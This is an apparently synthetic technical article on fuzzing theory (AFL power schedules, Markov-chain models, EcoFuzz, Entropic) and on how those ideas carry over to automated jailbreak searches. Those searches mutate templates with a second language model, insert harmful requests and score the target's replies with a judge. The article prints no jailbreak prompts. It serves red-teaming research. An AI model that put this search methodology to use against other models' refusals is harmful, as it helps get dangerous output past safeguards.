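# Lessons from software fuzzing for allocating effort in automated jailbreak search

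## How fuzzers and jailbreak searches work

Fuzzing tests software with a tool, the fuzzer, that generates many inputs, runs a program (the target) on each of them and records the failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Adobe now routinely fuzz their own products during development, and attackers fuzz them too.

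A large language model can also be a target. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do, at first wrote these prompts by hand. Many now use programs that repeatedly generate prompts, send them to the model and score the replies. Some of these programs copy their design from fuzzers. That design raises a question that fuzzing researchers have studied for a decade, namely which inputs should get the next attempts when there is only enough time and money to try a small fraction of them.

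### The loop in AFL

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, set the pattern that many later fuzzers follow. It keeps a corpus of inputs to mutate, each called a seed. To test a library that reads images, a user might start AFL with a single valid picture. AFL then repeats one cycle until the user stops it. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) write this cycle as a short algorithm: choose a seed, decide how many new inputs to make from it, make them, run each one, and sort the results.

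AFL takes seeds in the order they joined the corpus, but it skips many of them. For every part of the program that the corpus reaches, AFL marks as a favourite the seed that reaches it with the best combination of small size and short running time. While a favourite is waiting for its first turn, AFL skips other seeds 99% of the time, according to *Technical Details*, a document that Zalewski wrote for AFL and that its successor AFL++ still publishes. When no such favourite is waiting, AFL skips a non-favourite 95% of the time if it has already had a turn and 75% of the time if it has not.

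The number of new inputs made from the chosen seed is called its energy, and the rule that sets the energy is called a power schedule. According to *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, AFL multiplies a base score by 0.1 to 3 for the seed's speed and by 0.25 to 3 for the amount of code it reaches. AFL also raises the score for recently found seeds and for seeds many mutations removed from the starting files. A seed often gets about 80,000 new inputs, which takes roughly a minute.

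AFL creates new inputs by applying mutation operators, which are rules for changing a seed. Some are systematic, such as flipping each bit in turn or adding small integers to each byte. Others apply several random changes in a row, delete or copy blocks, or join parts of two seeds. None of these requires knowledge of the file format.

AFL runs the target on each resulting input under a tight time limit. If the target crashes, AFL saves the input as a finding. If not, AFL uses a test called the keep rule to decide whether to keep the input as a new seed or discard it. Fioraldi and colleagues consider the use of code coverage as feedback in this step the main difference between AFL and earlier fuzzers.

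### Edge coverage and hit-count buckets

Coverage records which parts of the program an input executed. A compiled program consists of basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no branch inside, and an edge is a step from one block to the next. When AFL prepares the target program, it adds a few instructions at each branch point. These instructions combine a random number for the previous block with one for the current block to get a position in a 64-kilobyte table, then add one to the counter there. After the run, the table shows which edges the input used and roughly how often. Edges carry more information than blocks because two inputs can visit the same blocks in a different order. AFL++ adds a practical reason to track edges, which is that security flaws are more often associated with an unexpected step between blocks than with reaching a new block.

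AFL counts how many times an input takes each edge and sorts each count into one of eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It uses buckets because exact counts would make far too many inputs look new. AFL keeps an input if it takes an edge that no earlier input took, or if its count for a known edge falls into a bucket that no earlier input reached for that edge.

Suppose a program has three blocks. Block A reads a file's header, B reads one record and repeats until none remain, and C closes the file. A file with one record uses the edges A→B and B→C. A file with two records adds a new edge, B→B, so AFL keeps it. Files with three, four and five records use B→B two, three and four times. Each of those counts falls in a new bucket, so AFL keeps those files too. AFL discards files with six, seven or eight records because their counts fall in the same 4–7 bucket as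 the five-record file. It keeps a file with nine records because the count reaches 8, which falls in the next bucket.

Each kept file shows behaviour that the corpus did not show before, so the keep rule is a novelty search. A kept file may be no closer to a crash than the first one. The rule is approximate because different edges can share a position in the table. This affects about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000, by AFL++'s estimate. The rule also misses inputs that follow familiar edges in a new overall order without producing a new bucket. AFL tells whole runs apart by taking a hash (a short fingerprint) of the full table, and "path" in writing on AFL usually means this hash.

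### Black-box, greybox and white-box testing

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) classifies fuzzers by how much they observe in each run. A black-box fuzzer observes only whether the program crashed. A greybox fuzzer, such as AFL, also collects partial information about the execution, such as the branches it took. A white-box fuzzer uses the meaning of the code, for instance by turning the conditions along one route through the program into equations and solving them for an input that takes that route. This analysis is slow, and a black-box fuzzer can run several orders of magnitude more tests in the same time.

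A greybox fuzzer can build on partial progress. Suppose a bug sits behind three checks on the input, and a random mutation gets past the first. Fioraldi and colleagues point out that a black-box fuzzer cannot detect this unless the program crashes at once, so the input is lost. AFL detects the new edge, keeps the input and mutates it further to try to pass the second check.

### The loop in a jailbreak search

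*CART* (2026) presents a general framework for automated red teaming in which a Challenger writes a test, a Target responds and a Judge evaluates the evidence. Jailbreak searches generally fit this description. The searches most similar to the fuzzer AFL mutate jailbreak templates, which are reusable prompts that can hold different harmful requests. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built one such search in *LLM-Fuzzer*, with code in a repository named GPTFuzz. Its steps can serve as a representative example.

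The corpus is a collection of templates; Yu and colleagues began with 77 that people had written. In each round, the search chooses a template at random, in rotation or by a rule that gives more weight to those with a good record. A second language model then mutates it. The mutation operators are instructions to that model, such as to rephrase a template, shorten it or blend it with another, because random bit flips would turn an English paragraph into gibberish. The search inserts a harmful request into the new template, sends the finished prompt to the target and passes the reply to a judge, a classifier or model that decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it does, the search adds the new template to the corpus; otherwise, it discards the template. Rounds continue until the search meets its goal or uses up its query budget.

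Human judges would be too slow for an automated jailbreak search. Yu and colleagues considered matching stock refusal phrases, which is cheap but inaccurate, and prompting a large commercial model to grade replies, which costs money and has a query limit. They instead trained a small text classifier on replies labelled by hand.

AFL and LLM-Fuzzer share vocabulary but have different rules for which inputs to keep. AFL stores crashing inputs separately and grows its corpus from inputs that did not crash but did something new. LLM-Fuzzer keeps only templates that succeed, so it discards those that nearly worked along with those that failed outright. The search can get a finer signal than yes or no by trying a template on several requests, but this takes more queries. For example, a template that produces 18 jailbreaks on 20 requests scores 0.9, which takes 20 queries to measure.

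### Where the match is loose

| | AFL | Jailbreak search |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file or string of bytes | A template with a harmful request inserted |
| Mutation | Fast, generic edits to bytes | Usually a rewrite by another language model |
| Feedback | Edges and hit-count buckets | Usually only the judge's verdict or score |
| Failure signal | A crash, which the system reports | A jailbreak, which the judge infers from the text |
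| Cost of one attempt | Often a few milliseconds or less | Calls to the target, often also to a mutating model and a judge |
| Repeatability | Usually the same behaviour each time | The reply can change from one attempt to the next |

Two people who run the same input on the same program will normally agree on whether it crashed. Crashes are an incomplete guide to a program's faults, since some errors do damage silently and one bug can cause many different crashes, but recognizing a crash takes no interpretation. Deciding whether a text is harmful does, and judges sometimes disagree. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) compared two language-model judges and found that their labels matched about 89% of the time. A wrong label distorts the final tally, and it can also put a useless template into the corpus, where the search keeps trying it.

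Conventional programs and language models also differ in repeatability. AFL runs each new seed several times to check whether its coverage stays the same. According to *Afl Fuzz Approach*, the manual for AFL's successor AFL++, most targets score 100% for this consistency. Exceptions have causes such as parallel threads or functions that are random by design. (The fuzzer's own mutations are random, so two complete runs of AFL, or trials, can still produce different findings.) A language model normally draws each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreak templates, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal,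 partial answer or compliance) on different tries.

At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, yet 5–12% of Larsen's requests still changed label, partly because of noise in the judge. Anthropic warns users of its interface that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic", and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same of commercial interfaces in general. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that one cause is batching, because servers process requests together and the arithmetic for one request can depend on the size of its batch. A single attempt, whether it ends in a refusal or a jailbreak, is therefore weak evidence of how often a prompt works.

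The lack of code coverage may matter most. A language model runs much the same code whatever a prompt means, so counting the edges executed would reveal very little. Yu and colleagues state that their search has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it. An AI agent that calls tools leaves a trace of its actions, and researchers with access to a model's internals have looked for substitutes for coverage. Most jailbreak searches have neither a trace nor access to internals, so they run a greybox loop with only black-box access.

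Fuzzers can also make attempts much faster than jailbreak searches. AFL++ advises its users to aim for more than 500 executions per second. The experiments in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used three language models, as attacker, target and judge, and one set of runs took 10 to 12 hours. In one of their designs, Yu and colleagues limited a whole search to 50,000 queries, fewer than the 80,000 inputs that AFL often generates from one seed in a minute. AFL's speed can make up for a wasteful rule for allocating attempts, but a jailbreak search is too slow to do the same.

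### The allocation problem

Every search of either kind has a fixed budget, in time, queries or money, and must divide it. In a jailbreak search the budget goes to four things: which seeds to mutate, which mutation operators to apply, which harmful requests to try, and how often to repeat the same prompt. If *m* is the cost of one mutation, *a* the cost of one query to the target, *j* the cost of one verdict, and *r*(*t*, *q*) the number of times the search tries new template *t* on request *q*, then

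total cost = Σ over templates *t* of [ *m* + Σ over requests *q* of *r*(*t*, *q*) × (*a* + *j*) ].

In AFL, the expression simplifies to the number of inputs times the effort of making and running each one, because AFL tests one program without a separate judge, and there is little reason to run an input twice.

Designers often treat the first two choices separately. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a fuzzing-style search, has one procedure for picking the seed and another for picking the mutation rule. The choice among requests also has a counterpart in software fuzzing. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) ask how someone with one ordinary computer should divide fuzzing time among 1,000 programs. Repeating the same prompt has almost no counterpart there. A prompt that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but there is no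 way to distinguish it in advance from a prompt that never succeeds, which would waste all ten tries.

Scheduling is difficult mainly because the search has limited information about its seeds. It can spend an attempt on a seed that has done well so far or on one that has been tried little. Manès and colleagues describe this conflict between exploiting and exploring as common to every scheduling algorithm in fuzzing. A black-box scheduler can use only past outcomes and the time spent on each seed. Those outcomes also become less useful for prediction, because a seed that has already exposed its easy bugs is less likely to expose another.

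*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) formalizes one version of the problem. Given a fixed library of attacks, a request, a target model and a defence, the scheduler must order the attacks to maximize the probability that at least one of the first *K* succeeds. This isolates the question of order, because mutation never adds attacks to the library and every request gets the same number of attempts, *K*.

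How a search should divide its queries depends as much on its goal as on its query budget. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adds explicit constraints on diversity and coverage to the query limit, so that a search cannot meet its goal by finding many copies of one failure. Two experiments by Yu and colleagues show how much the goal alone can change the division. Both used 100 harmful requests and at most 50,000 queries per target model. In the first, each request had its own search of up to 500 queries, which stopped at the first jailbreak, so the experiment could try as many as 50,000 different templates once each. In the second, the awas to find a template that works on many requests, so every new template was tried on all 100 of them, and 50,000 queries were enough for 500 templates.

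## The Markov-chain model and power schedules

A fuzzer could calculate how to divide its budget among seeds if it had the probability that each one would lead to something new. Böhme and colleagues built their Markov-chain model to derive that calculation, and used the model to design AFLFast, a version of AFL with different power schedules. How much of this applies to a language model depends on the assumptions behind their reasoning.

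### Paths as states

A Markov chain describes a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In this model, each state is a path, which in AFL means a hashed coverage record. The transition probability pᵢⱼ is the chance that one random mutation of the seed for path i produces an input that takes path j.

Böhme and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny program that reads four characters and crashes only on "bad!". The program checks the characters in order and stops at the first wrong one, so it has five paths, numbered 0 to 4 by how many leading characters are right. A mutation picks one of the four characters and replaces it with one of 256 possible values. The seed "bill" is on path 1. To reach path 2, the mutation must pick the second character (a chance of 1/4) and change it to "a" (1/256), so p₁₂ is 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰. About a quarter of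 mutations change the "b" and lead back to path 0, and the other three quarters stay on path 1.

Two inputs can take the same path and still have different neighbours. For example, "bill" and "bid!" both take path 1, but only "bid!" can become the crashing input through a single mutation. If every new input became the next seed, pᵢⱼ would therefore depend on how the fuzzer had arrived at path i. Böhme and colleagues avoid this by tying each discovered path to one fixed seed. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the sequence of outputs is generally not a Markov chain, and they instead define their chain on the inputs together with the fuzzer's internal state, such as its corpus and counts.

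The states in the 2017 model are the discovered paths, S⁺, and the undiscovered paths that some seed can reach in one mutation, S⁻. An undiscovered path has no seed yet, so nobody can measure where its mutations would lead. The model fills the gap with two assumptions. One is symmetry: a mutation leads from undiscovered path i to discovered path j as often as from j to i, so pᵢⱼ = pⱼᵢ. The other is that path i has no undiscovered neighbours of its own, which leaves all the remaining probability at i:

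pᵢᵢ = 1 − Σ pⱼᵢ, summed over the discovered paths j.

The original conference paper by Böhme and colleagues made both assumptions "without loss of generality". The journal version rightly dropped that phrase, since the "bad!" program violates both assumptions. Suppose the fuzzer knows only path 0. The symmetry assumption then puts the chance of falling back from path 1 to path 0 at 1/1,024, when it is really about 1/4. Path 1 also has an undiscovered neighbour, path 2.

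The error carries over to the chain's stationary distribution, the set of values πⱼ that sum to 1 and satisfy πⱼ = Σ πᵢpᵢⱼ. In a very long random walk through the chain, πⱼ is the share of time spent in state j. For a chain with only paths 0 and 1, assuming symmetry gives each path half of the time. The real probabilities give path 0 about 256 times as much as path 1, as expected when one string in 256 starts with "b". AFLFast estimates πᵢ from the run itself instead of using the assumed values. Its estimate is f(i)/n, the share of all n inputs so far that took path i. That share also depends on which seeds the fuzzer happened to mutate, so it only roughly approximates the model's distribution.

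The distribution is very uneven in practice. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program. AFL had generated only one input for 30% of the paths it discovered, and between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each for another 10%. The common paths often belong to invalid files that the program rejects. Böhme and colleagues call a neighbourhood of paths high-density if its average πᵢ is above the average for the seeds, and low-density if it is below.

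Most of these chains also mix rapidly, meaning that after a few moves the walker's position hardly depends on where it started. In the paper's hypothetical example of a library that reads images, 90% of the mutations of a valid picture lead to the path for rejected files, as do 99.999% of the mutations of an invalid one. Most new inputs are therefore invalid within a few generations of a valid starting picture. AFL generates many mutations of every seed, which makes sense for the valid pictures it starts with, since their neighbours may also be valid, but much less sense for the thousandth seed that the program rejects.

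Strictly speaking, each discovery creates a new chain, because a path that was undiscovered now has a seed, but the transition probabilities of the existing seeds stay the same. Böhme and colleagues argue informally that the stationary distribution changes less and less as discoveries become rarer.

### The expected cost of a discovery

Let X be the number of mutations of the seed for path i that the fuzzer needs to find path j, and write p for pᵢⱼ. With probability p, the first mutation succeeds and X is 1. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the fuzzer has spent one mutation and is back where it began. The expected value therefore satisfies

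E[X] = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 + E[X]),

which simplifies to E[X] = 1/p. Moving from path 1 to path 2 in the "bad!" program takes 1,024 mutations on average.

The derivation assumes only that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success, so the doubtful assumptions about undiscovered paths do not affect it. But the result is an average, and a fuzzer that stops after 1/p mutations still misses path j about 37% of the time. Raising the chance of finding it to 95% takes about three times as many mutations. If a mutation could reach any of several undiscovered paths, the expected number of mutations needed to find the first one is 1 divided by the sum of their probabilities.

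An ideal fuzzer would choose a seed that needs relatively few mutations to reach a rare path and mutate it 1/p times, where p is the probability that a single mutation of that seed reaches the path. In practice, p is unknown for a path that the fuzzer has never reached, so a power schedule has to guess how many mutations to assign.

### The schedules as formulas

Böhme and colleagues compare six schedules, which use these quantities:

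- s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed for path i.
- f(i) is the number of generated inputs, from any seed, that took path i, and μ is the average of f(i) over all discovered paths.
- α(i) is the energy that AFL itself would assign, based on the seed's speed, coverage and age.
- β is a constant greater than 1, which reduces AFL's figure.
- M is the most energy a seed can get in one visit, about 160,000 inputs in AFL.

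The last two columns of the table show an invented example with α(i) = 10,000, β = 10, s(i) = 10 and μ = 1,000.

| Schedule | Energy | Rare path, f(i) = 32 | Common path, f(i) = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High constant (EXPLOIT, used by AFL) | α(i) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Low constant (EXPLORE) | α(i)/β | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cut-off exponential (COE) | 0 if f(i) > μ; otherwise the smaller of (α(i)/β) × 2^s(i) and M | 160,000 | 0 |
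| Exponential (FAST) | the smaller of (α(i)/β) × 2^s(i)/f(i) and M | 32,000 | 32 |
| Linear (LINEAR) | the smaller of (α(i)/β) × s(i)/f(i) and M | 313 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic (QUAD) | the smaller of (α(i)/β) × s(i)²/f(i) and M | 3,125 | 3 |

Energy starts low because the fuzzer has almost no information about a new seed. Fuzzing the seed briefly takes little compute and helps show whether its mutants mostly follow paths that have already been exercised often.

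Energy then rises with each visit because 1/p is unknown and may be large. Suppose successive visits last 1, 2, 4, 8, ... mutations. Each visit is one mutation longer than all the earlier ones combined, so a fuzzer that makes its discovery partway through a visit and still completes the visit uses less than twice the mutations the discovery required. A constant schedule can overshoot by nearly a full visit, even when the discovery was easy.

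Energy falls as f(i) rises for two reasons. The first is that common paths get plenty of inputs anyway, from mutating other seeds. The second is an assumption about programs, which does not follow from the model, that rare paths are more likely to belong to valid inputs that make the program do different things. The count f(i) measures how easy path i is to reach, not what the fuzzer can reach from it, so a rare path may still lead to nothing new.

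The Markov model relates fairly loosely to the final power schedule, and Bell's course notes (2021, *Lesson 10*) end by asking students how the two are connected. The result 1/p motivates energy that grows, and the uneven stationary distribution motivates dividing by f(i), but the AFLFast paper itself calls the particular formulas heuristics. FAST did best in that paper's experiments. Later defaults differ. Ubuntu's manual for AFL++ 4.04c gives FAST as the default, while Debian's *afl-fuzz* manual gives EXPLORE, the low constant schedule. AFL++'s documentation also warns that AFLFast seems to perform poorly when several fuzzers share a corpus, because the path estimates are wrong for seeds that arrive from another fuzzer.

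### Counting inputs in the "bad!" example

Suppose a fuzzer starts on path 0 of the "bad!" program with a constant energy of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. During the first visit, about 64 of the mutated strings will start with "b". One would be enough, but the fuzzer completes the visit before moving on. The same happens for "ba" and "bad", so by the end of the visit that produces "bad!", the fuzzer has generated 4 × 2¹⁶ = 2¹⁸ inputs, or about 262,000.

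The expected minimum is 2¹⁰ for each of the four steps, or 2¹² = 4,096 in total. Böhme and colleagues show that the cut-off exponential schedule gets close to this. With α(i)/β = 1, the fuzzer mutates the first seed once on the first visit, then 2 times, 4 times and so on up to 512, for a total of 1,023 mutations. That is about the expected number needed to produce a string that starts with "b". Once the fuzzer has that string, the old seed's path is more common than average, so the schedule cuts the old seed's energy to zero and doubles the new seed's energy on each visit in the same way.

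A doubling visit usually continues after the discovery, so the real average for each step is about 1.4 times the minimum. The constant schedule still needs roughly 40 times as many attempts. A program that typed four random characters at a time and kept no seeds would need 2³² attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. Most of the saving over random typing therefore comes from keeping partial successes as seeds, which cuts the number of attempts from 2³² to 2¹⁸. The schedule reduces it further, to about 2¹².

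Another example uses a constant schedule with a much smaller energy of 512, starting from "ball". A visit to the right seed then has only about a 39% chance of producing the next discovery, so the fuzzer has to go through its queue several times. It reaches the crash after 11 visits and 5,632 inputs, of which 2,560 took path 0 and only 256 took path 3, the one next to the crash. A constant close to the true 1/p wastes few inputs on any one visit, but the fuzzer still returns to crowded paths as often as to promising ones.

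All these schedules use the same mutation operators, so they leave every pᵢⱼ unchanged. Böhme and colleagues stress that, given enough time, AFLFast should expose the same vulnerabilities as AFL, only sooner. If no operator could write an exclamation mark, p₃₄ would be zero and no schedule would find the crash. Changing the operators, or how often the fuzzer uses each one, does change the probabilities. In *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling*, learning which operators to use produced larger gains over AFL than the best seed-selection methods of the time.

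### EcoFuzz treats seeds as slot machines

The Markov model relies on the transition probabilities pᵢⱼ but offers no way to learn them. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *EcoFuzz* that working them out for a real program would take manual analysis of its source code. They treat scheduling as a multi-armed bandit problem instead. In the classic version, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to good ones. In EcoFuzz, each seed is a machine, each mutation is a play, and a new path is the payout.

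Fuzzing breaks two rules of the classic game, which has a fixed number of machines with fixed odds. Every new path adds a seed, and it also makes further payouts less likely, because a path can be new only once. If the fuzzer has found n paths, the chance that the next mutation of seed i pays out is

1 − Σ pᵢⱼ, summed over the n known paths j.

This chance can only fall as n grows. Yue and colleagues therefore start from the adversarial bandit, a version that makes no statistical assumption about how payouts arise. They still have to alter it, because its standard algorithms require a fixed number of machines.

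The obvious way to estimate the chance is to replace each pᵢⱼ with the observed share of the seed's mutations that took path j. The answer is always zero, because every path that the fuzzer has observed is now a known path. EcoFuzz uses a substitute that only ranks the seeds:

score = 1 − fᵢᵢ/√i,

where fᵢᵢ is the share of the seed's mutations that stayed on its own path and i is its position in the order of discovery. A seed scores well if its mutations often lead elsewhere, or if it is recent and the fuzzer has had less time to exhaust its surroundings. With half of its mutations staying put, the 4th seed scores 0.75 and the 100th scores 0.95.

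EcoFuzz applies this ranking only when it has tried every seed. Until then, it visits the untried seeds in order. Their energy depends on C, the average number of inputs generated per new path found so far. A seed gets C inputs if its path is rare, C/2 if it is more common and C/4 if more than C inputs have already taken it. For example, after a million inputs and 500 new paths, C is 2,000, and a seed gets 500 inputs if 3,000 have already taken its path. Once it has tried every seed, EcoFuzz doubles a seed's energy after a visit that finds no new path, up to 16C. It also lowers later allocations if recent discoveries came early in their visits and left energy unused.

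Yue and colleagues report that, on 14 programs, EcoFuzz found 2.14 times as many paths as AFL with 32% fewer inputs. EcoFuzz's schedule is designed to maximize the number of paths found, so the result is more direct evidence that it finds paths than that it finds bugs. The theory assumes a stateless program, in which the path depends only on the current input.

### Entropic measures the information from each seed

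In *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, Böhme, Manès and Cha (2020) address the weakness in dividing by f(i). Their schedule, Entropic, is based on what a seed's mutations do rather than how rare the seed's own path is. They borrow a term from ecology and call each behaviour of the program a species. In their implementation, a species is a branch combined with a rough count of how often the input took it. Mutating a seed samples from the species around it, and species k has probability pₖ of appearing.

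The energy of a seed depends on its entropy, a standard measure of how much an observer learns from each sample. If each input belongs to one species, the formula is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The Entropic paper explains entropy with urns of coloured balls. An urn with three quarters of its balls in one colour and one quarter in another has an entropy of 0.56. An even split between two colours gives 0.69, and half in one colour with a quarter in each of two others gives 1.04. A seed whose mutations nearly all end in the same error message has low entropy, like the first urn. An input to a real program usually takes many branches, so Entropic rescales the branch probabilities to sum to 1 before computing entropy.

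Böhme, Manès and Cha prove that when each input belongs to exactly one species, the entropy H equals the sum of Δ(n)/n over all n ≥ 1. Here Δ(n) is the number of new species a fuzzer can expect from its next input after n inputs. Early discoveries count the most in this sum, so high entropy means that a fuzzer starting from nothing would find species quickly.

A seed's entropy does not fall as the fuzzer runs out of new discoveries near that seed, because applying the same operators to the same seed always produces the same probabilities. EcoFuzz treats this decline in discoveries as central, while Entropic captures it only indirectly, by counting only species that are still rare across the whole run. Species drop out of the calculation as they become common, and a threshold of 4,096 inputs worked best in Entropic's tests. Entropic adopted this rule for a different reason, which was that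 a few species triggered by nearly every input made all the seeds look alike.

A direct estimate gives a new seed an entropy of zero because it has no data yet, so the fuzzer would never choose it. Entropic tested a screening phase that mutated each new seed a fixed number of times, but this used too much energy that could have gone into discoveries. Instead, it adds one imaginary sighting of every known species to each seed's record. A new seed then starts with the highest possible entropy, and real results gradually replace the imaginary ones. Entropic uses entropy as a weight when it picks the next seed and makes one new input per pick, so energy here is the probability of picking a seed rather than the length of a visit.

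The schedule went into LibFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer. By 2023, when Fraser introduced a reprint of the paper, the schedule was LibFuzzer's default and ran on 100,000 machines. Fraser praised the paper for explaining why the schedule works, in a field that had valued bug counts over theory.

### The assumptions when the target is a language model

All three models need a way to tell behaviours apart. AFL uses its coverage hash, which works if the program behaves consistently, and AFL++ recommends countermeasures if consistency falls below 80% or 90%. A jailbreak search has no such hash. If it uses the judge's verdict, there are only two states, refusal and jailbreak. LLM-Fuzzer adds only successful templates to its corpus, so all its new seeds would be in the same state with the same f(i), and dividing by f(i) could not separate them. If the search uses the exact text of the reply, nearly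 every reply would be its own state with a count of one, because long replies rarely repeat word for word.

A workable state has to be something in between, such as a category of behaviour. Böhme, Manès and Cha note that a tester who cannot see inside the program could treat distinct outputs as species. This would suit a language model if the search grouped similar replies. But random variation in the target also raises entropy. A template that gets a refusal on one try and a partial answer on the next looks informative, even if the two prompts are identical and the search has learned nothing about the template's neighbours.

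The model also requires stable transition probabilities, and random replies do not violate this requirement. If a mutation leads to a jailbreak 2% of the time, counting the randomness of both the mutation and the reply, the expected number of attempts is still 50. But random replies mean that a seed no longer has one fixed state. A template that succeeded once by luck enters the corpus as a "jailbreak" seed, although it may usually produce refusals.

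The probabilities shift if the developer updates the model or its filters, or if the mutating model reads earlier attempts and changes its approach. Carrying a conversation over from one attempt to the next would also violate EcoFuzz's assumption that the target is stateless.

Xu and colleagues directly tested whether transitions between states remain stable during a search. They ran mutation-based prompt searches on small language models and used the class of the model's output as the state. For every mutation rule, they found no statistically significant difference between the transitions in the first and second halves of each run. This is modest evidence of stability, because they had chosen mutation rules that depend only on the current state, and because a test on a few broad classes can miss changes within a class.

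The hardest requirement to meet is estimating success rates from few enough attempts. To estimate a success rate of 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point, a search needs about 400 attempts. Entropic runs its targets 10,000 to 100,000 times per second, so 400 attempts take at most 0.04 seconds, yet the Entropic paper still found screening too wasteful. For the 77 templates that LLM-Fuzzer starts with, the same precision would take about 31,000 queries, or more than 60% of a budget of 50,000. If the success rate is 10%, an estimate with the same relative precision takes only 36 attempts per template. A search can therefore get good estimates within its budget mainly against weak targets, where it least needs a clever schedule.

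Doubling the energy at each visit requires no estimate of p, but it needs enough queries for several doublings. Visiting each of 77 templates three times, with one, two and then four attempts, takes 539 queries, more than the 500 that Yu and colleagues allowed for each request in one of their experiments.

Entropic's imaginary sightings avoid a separate screening phase, but they outweigh the real data when there is little of it. Suppose a search sorts replies into 20 categories and has tried two templates five times each. One template's replies all fell into the same category, and the other's fell into five different ones. With one imaginary sighting per category, their entropies are 2.79 and 2.94, so the search would choose the more varied template only about 5% more often.

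## Experiments on schedules and on which inputs to keep

A schedule that saves thousands of attempts on a four-character toy program may help much less on real software. The most informative experiments change one part of a fuzzer, keep the rest fixed and count the bugs found. Researchers have done this for energy, the order of the queue and the rule for which inputs to keep.

### AFLFast against AFL

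Böhme and colleagues tested AFLFast mainly on GNU binutils, a collection of tools for examining compiled programs. These tools are hard to fuzz because an input has to resemble a program file before much of the code will run. Each fuzzer ran eight times on each tool, always starting from an empty file. Each run lasted 24 hours on nm and six hours on the other five tools.

On nm, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. AFL found six of them and took about seven times as long on average. The smallest gap was 2.78 hours for AFLFast against 10.68 for AFL, and the largest was 0.87 against 12.18. AFL did not find the other three, which each took AFLFast between 3.9 and 5.5 hours on average.

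After six hours on c++filt, AFLFast had roughly ten times as many unique crashes as AFL. On objdump it had 30 and AFL had none, and neither fuzzer crashed readelf, size or strings. AFL counts unique crashes by path, so a schedule that reaches more paths tends to raise the count even if it finds no more bugs. The time taken to find each vulnerability is better evidence than the crash counts.

The widest test covered 150 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA organized for automated hacking systems. AFLFast exposed errors 19 times faster than AFL on average. In one run, AFLFast found seven errors that AFL missed, and AFL found four that AFLFast missed. Böhme and colleagues call this an independent evaluation, but Team Codejitsu, which ran it, collaborated with them and used AFLFast in its contest entry.

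AFLFast left AFL's keep rule unchanged but altered both the energy formula and the choice of seeds. It also postponed the systematic mutations that AFL applies to each new seed, because these would use far more than the small energy of a first visit. According to Fioraldi and colleagues, AFL without its systematic mutations always beat standard AFL on coverage in earlier tests, so some of AFLFast's lead may come from the delay alone.

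Comparing the six schedules over 24 hours shows more clearly what the formula contributes. The exponential schedule, FAST, found the most unique crashes, and the cut-off exponential schedule came close. Both found about 50% more than the linear, quadratic and low constant schedules, and AFL's high constant came last. Since AFLFast's lead over AFL was about tenfold or more, most of it probably came from changes that the low constant shares, such as putting little effort into each new seed. The low constant led at the start, when moving quickly from seed to seed worked well, so a shorter test would have had a different winner.

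Böhme and colleagues also held the exponential schedule fixed and varied how AFLFast picks seeds. One change redefined the favourites as the seeds it had chosen least often, with ties going to the seed with the rarest path. Another ordered the queue by the same criteria. Together, the changes nearly doubled the number of unique crashes after 24 hours. Redefining the favourites helped a little on its own, but reordering the queue alone had no visible effect. One likely reason is that AFL skips most seeds that aren't favourites, so a better order achieves little until the right seeds are favourites.

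### Replacing one feature of AFL at a time

Fioraldi and colleagues replaced features of AFL one at a time. They tested each variant on 25 programs with known bugs from FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, running 20 trials of 23 hours per program. A variant's score on a program is its median number of bugs as a percentage of the best variant's, and the table gives the average over all programs. AFL's score differs between rows because the best variant differs, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

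| Feature | Average score of each variant |
|---|---|
| Keep rule | Novelty search (AFL) 83.32; novelty and fitness 83.08; fitness alone 70.17 |
| Measure of novelty | Edges only 88.09; edges with hit counts (AFL) 74.36 |
| Energy | Random 93.52; AFL's formula 90.51; always the maximum 88.88; AFL's formula without its bonus for new seeds 87.63; always the minimum 81.06 |
| Queue order | Newest first 90.33; oldest first (AFL) 82.94; random 82.94 |

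The alternative to novelty search was a fitness score, which rates each input on a single scale and keeps those that rate highest. Fioraldi and colleagues borrowed a simple one from an earlier fuzzer, VUzzer. If an input executes a set B of basic blocks, and block b runs freq(b) times, then

fitness = |B| × Σ log₂ freq(b), summed over the blocks in B,

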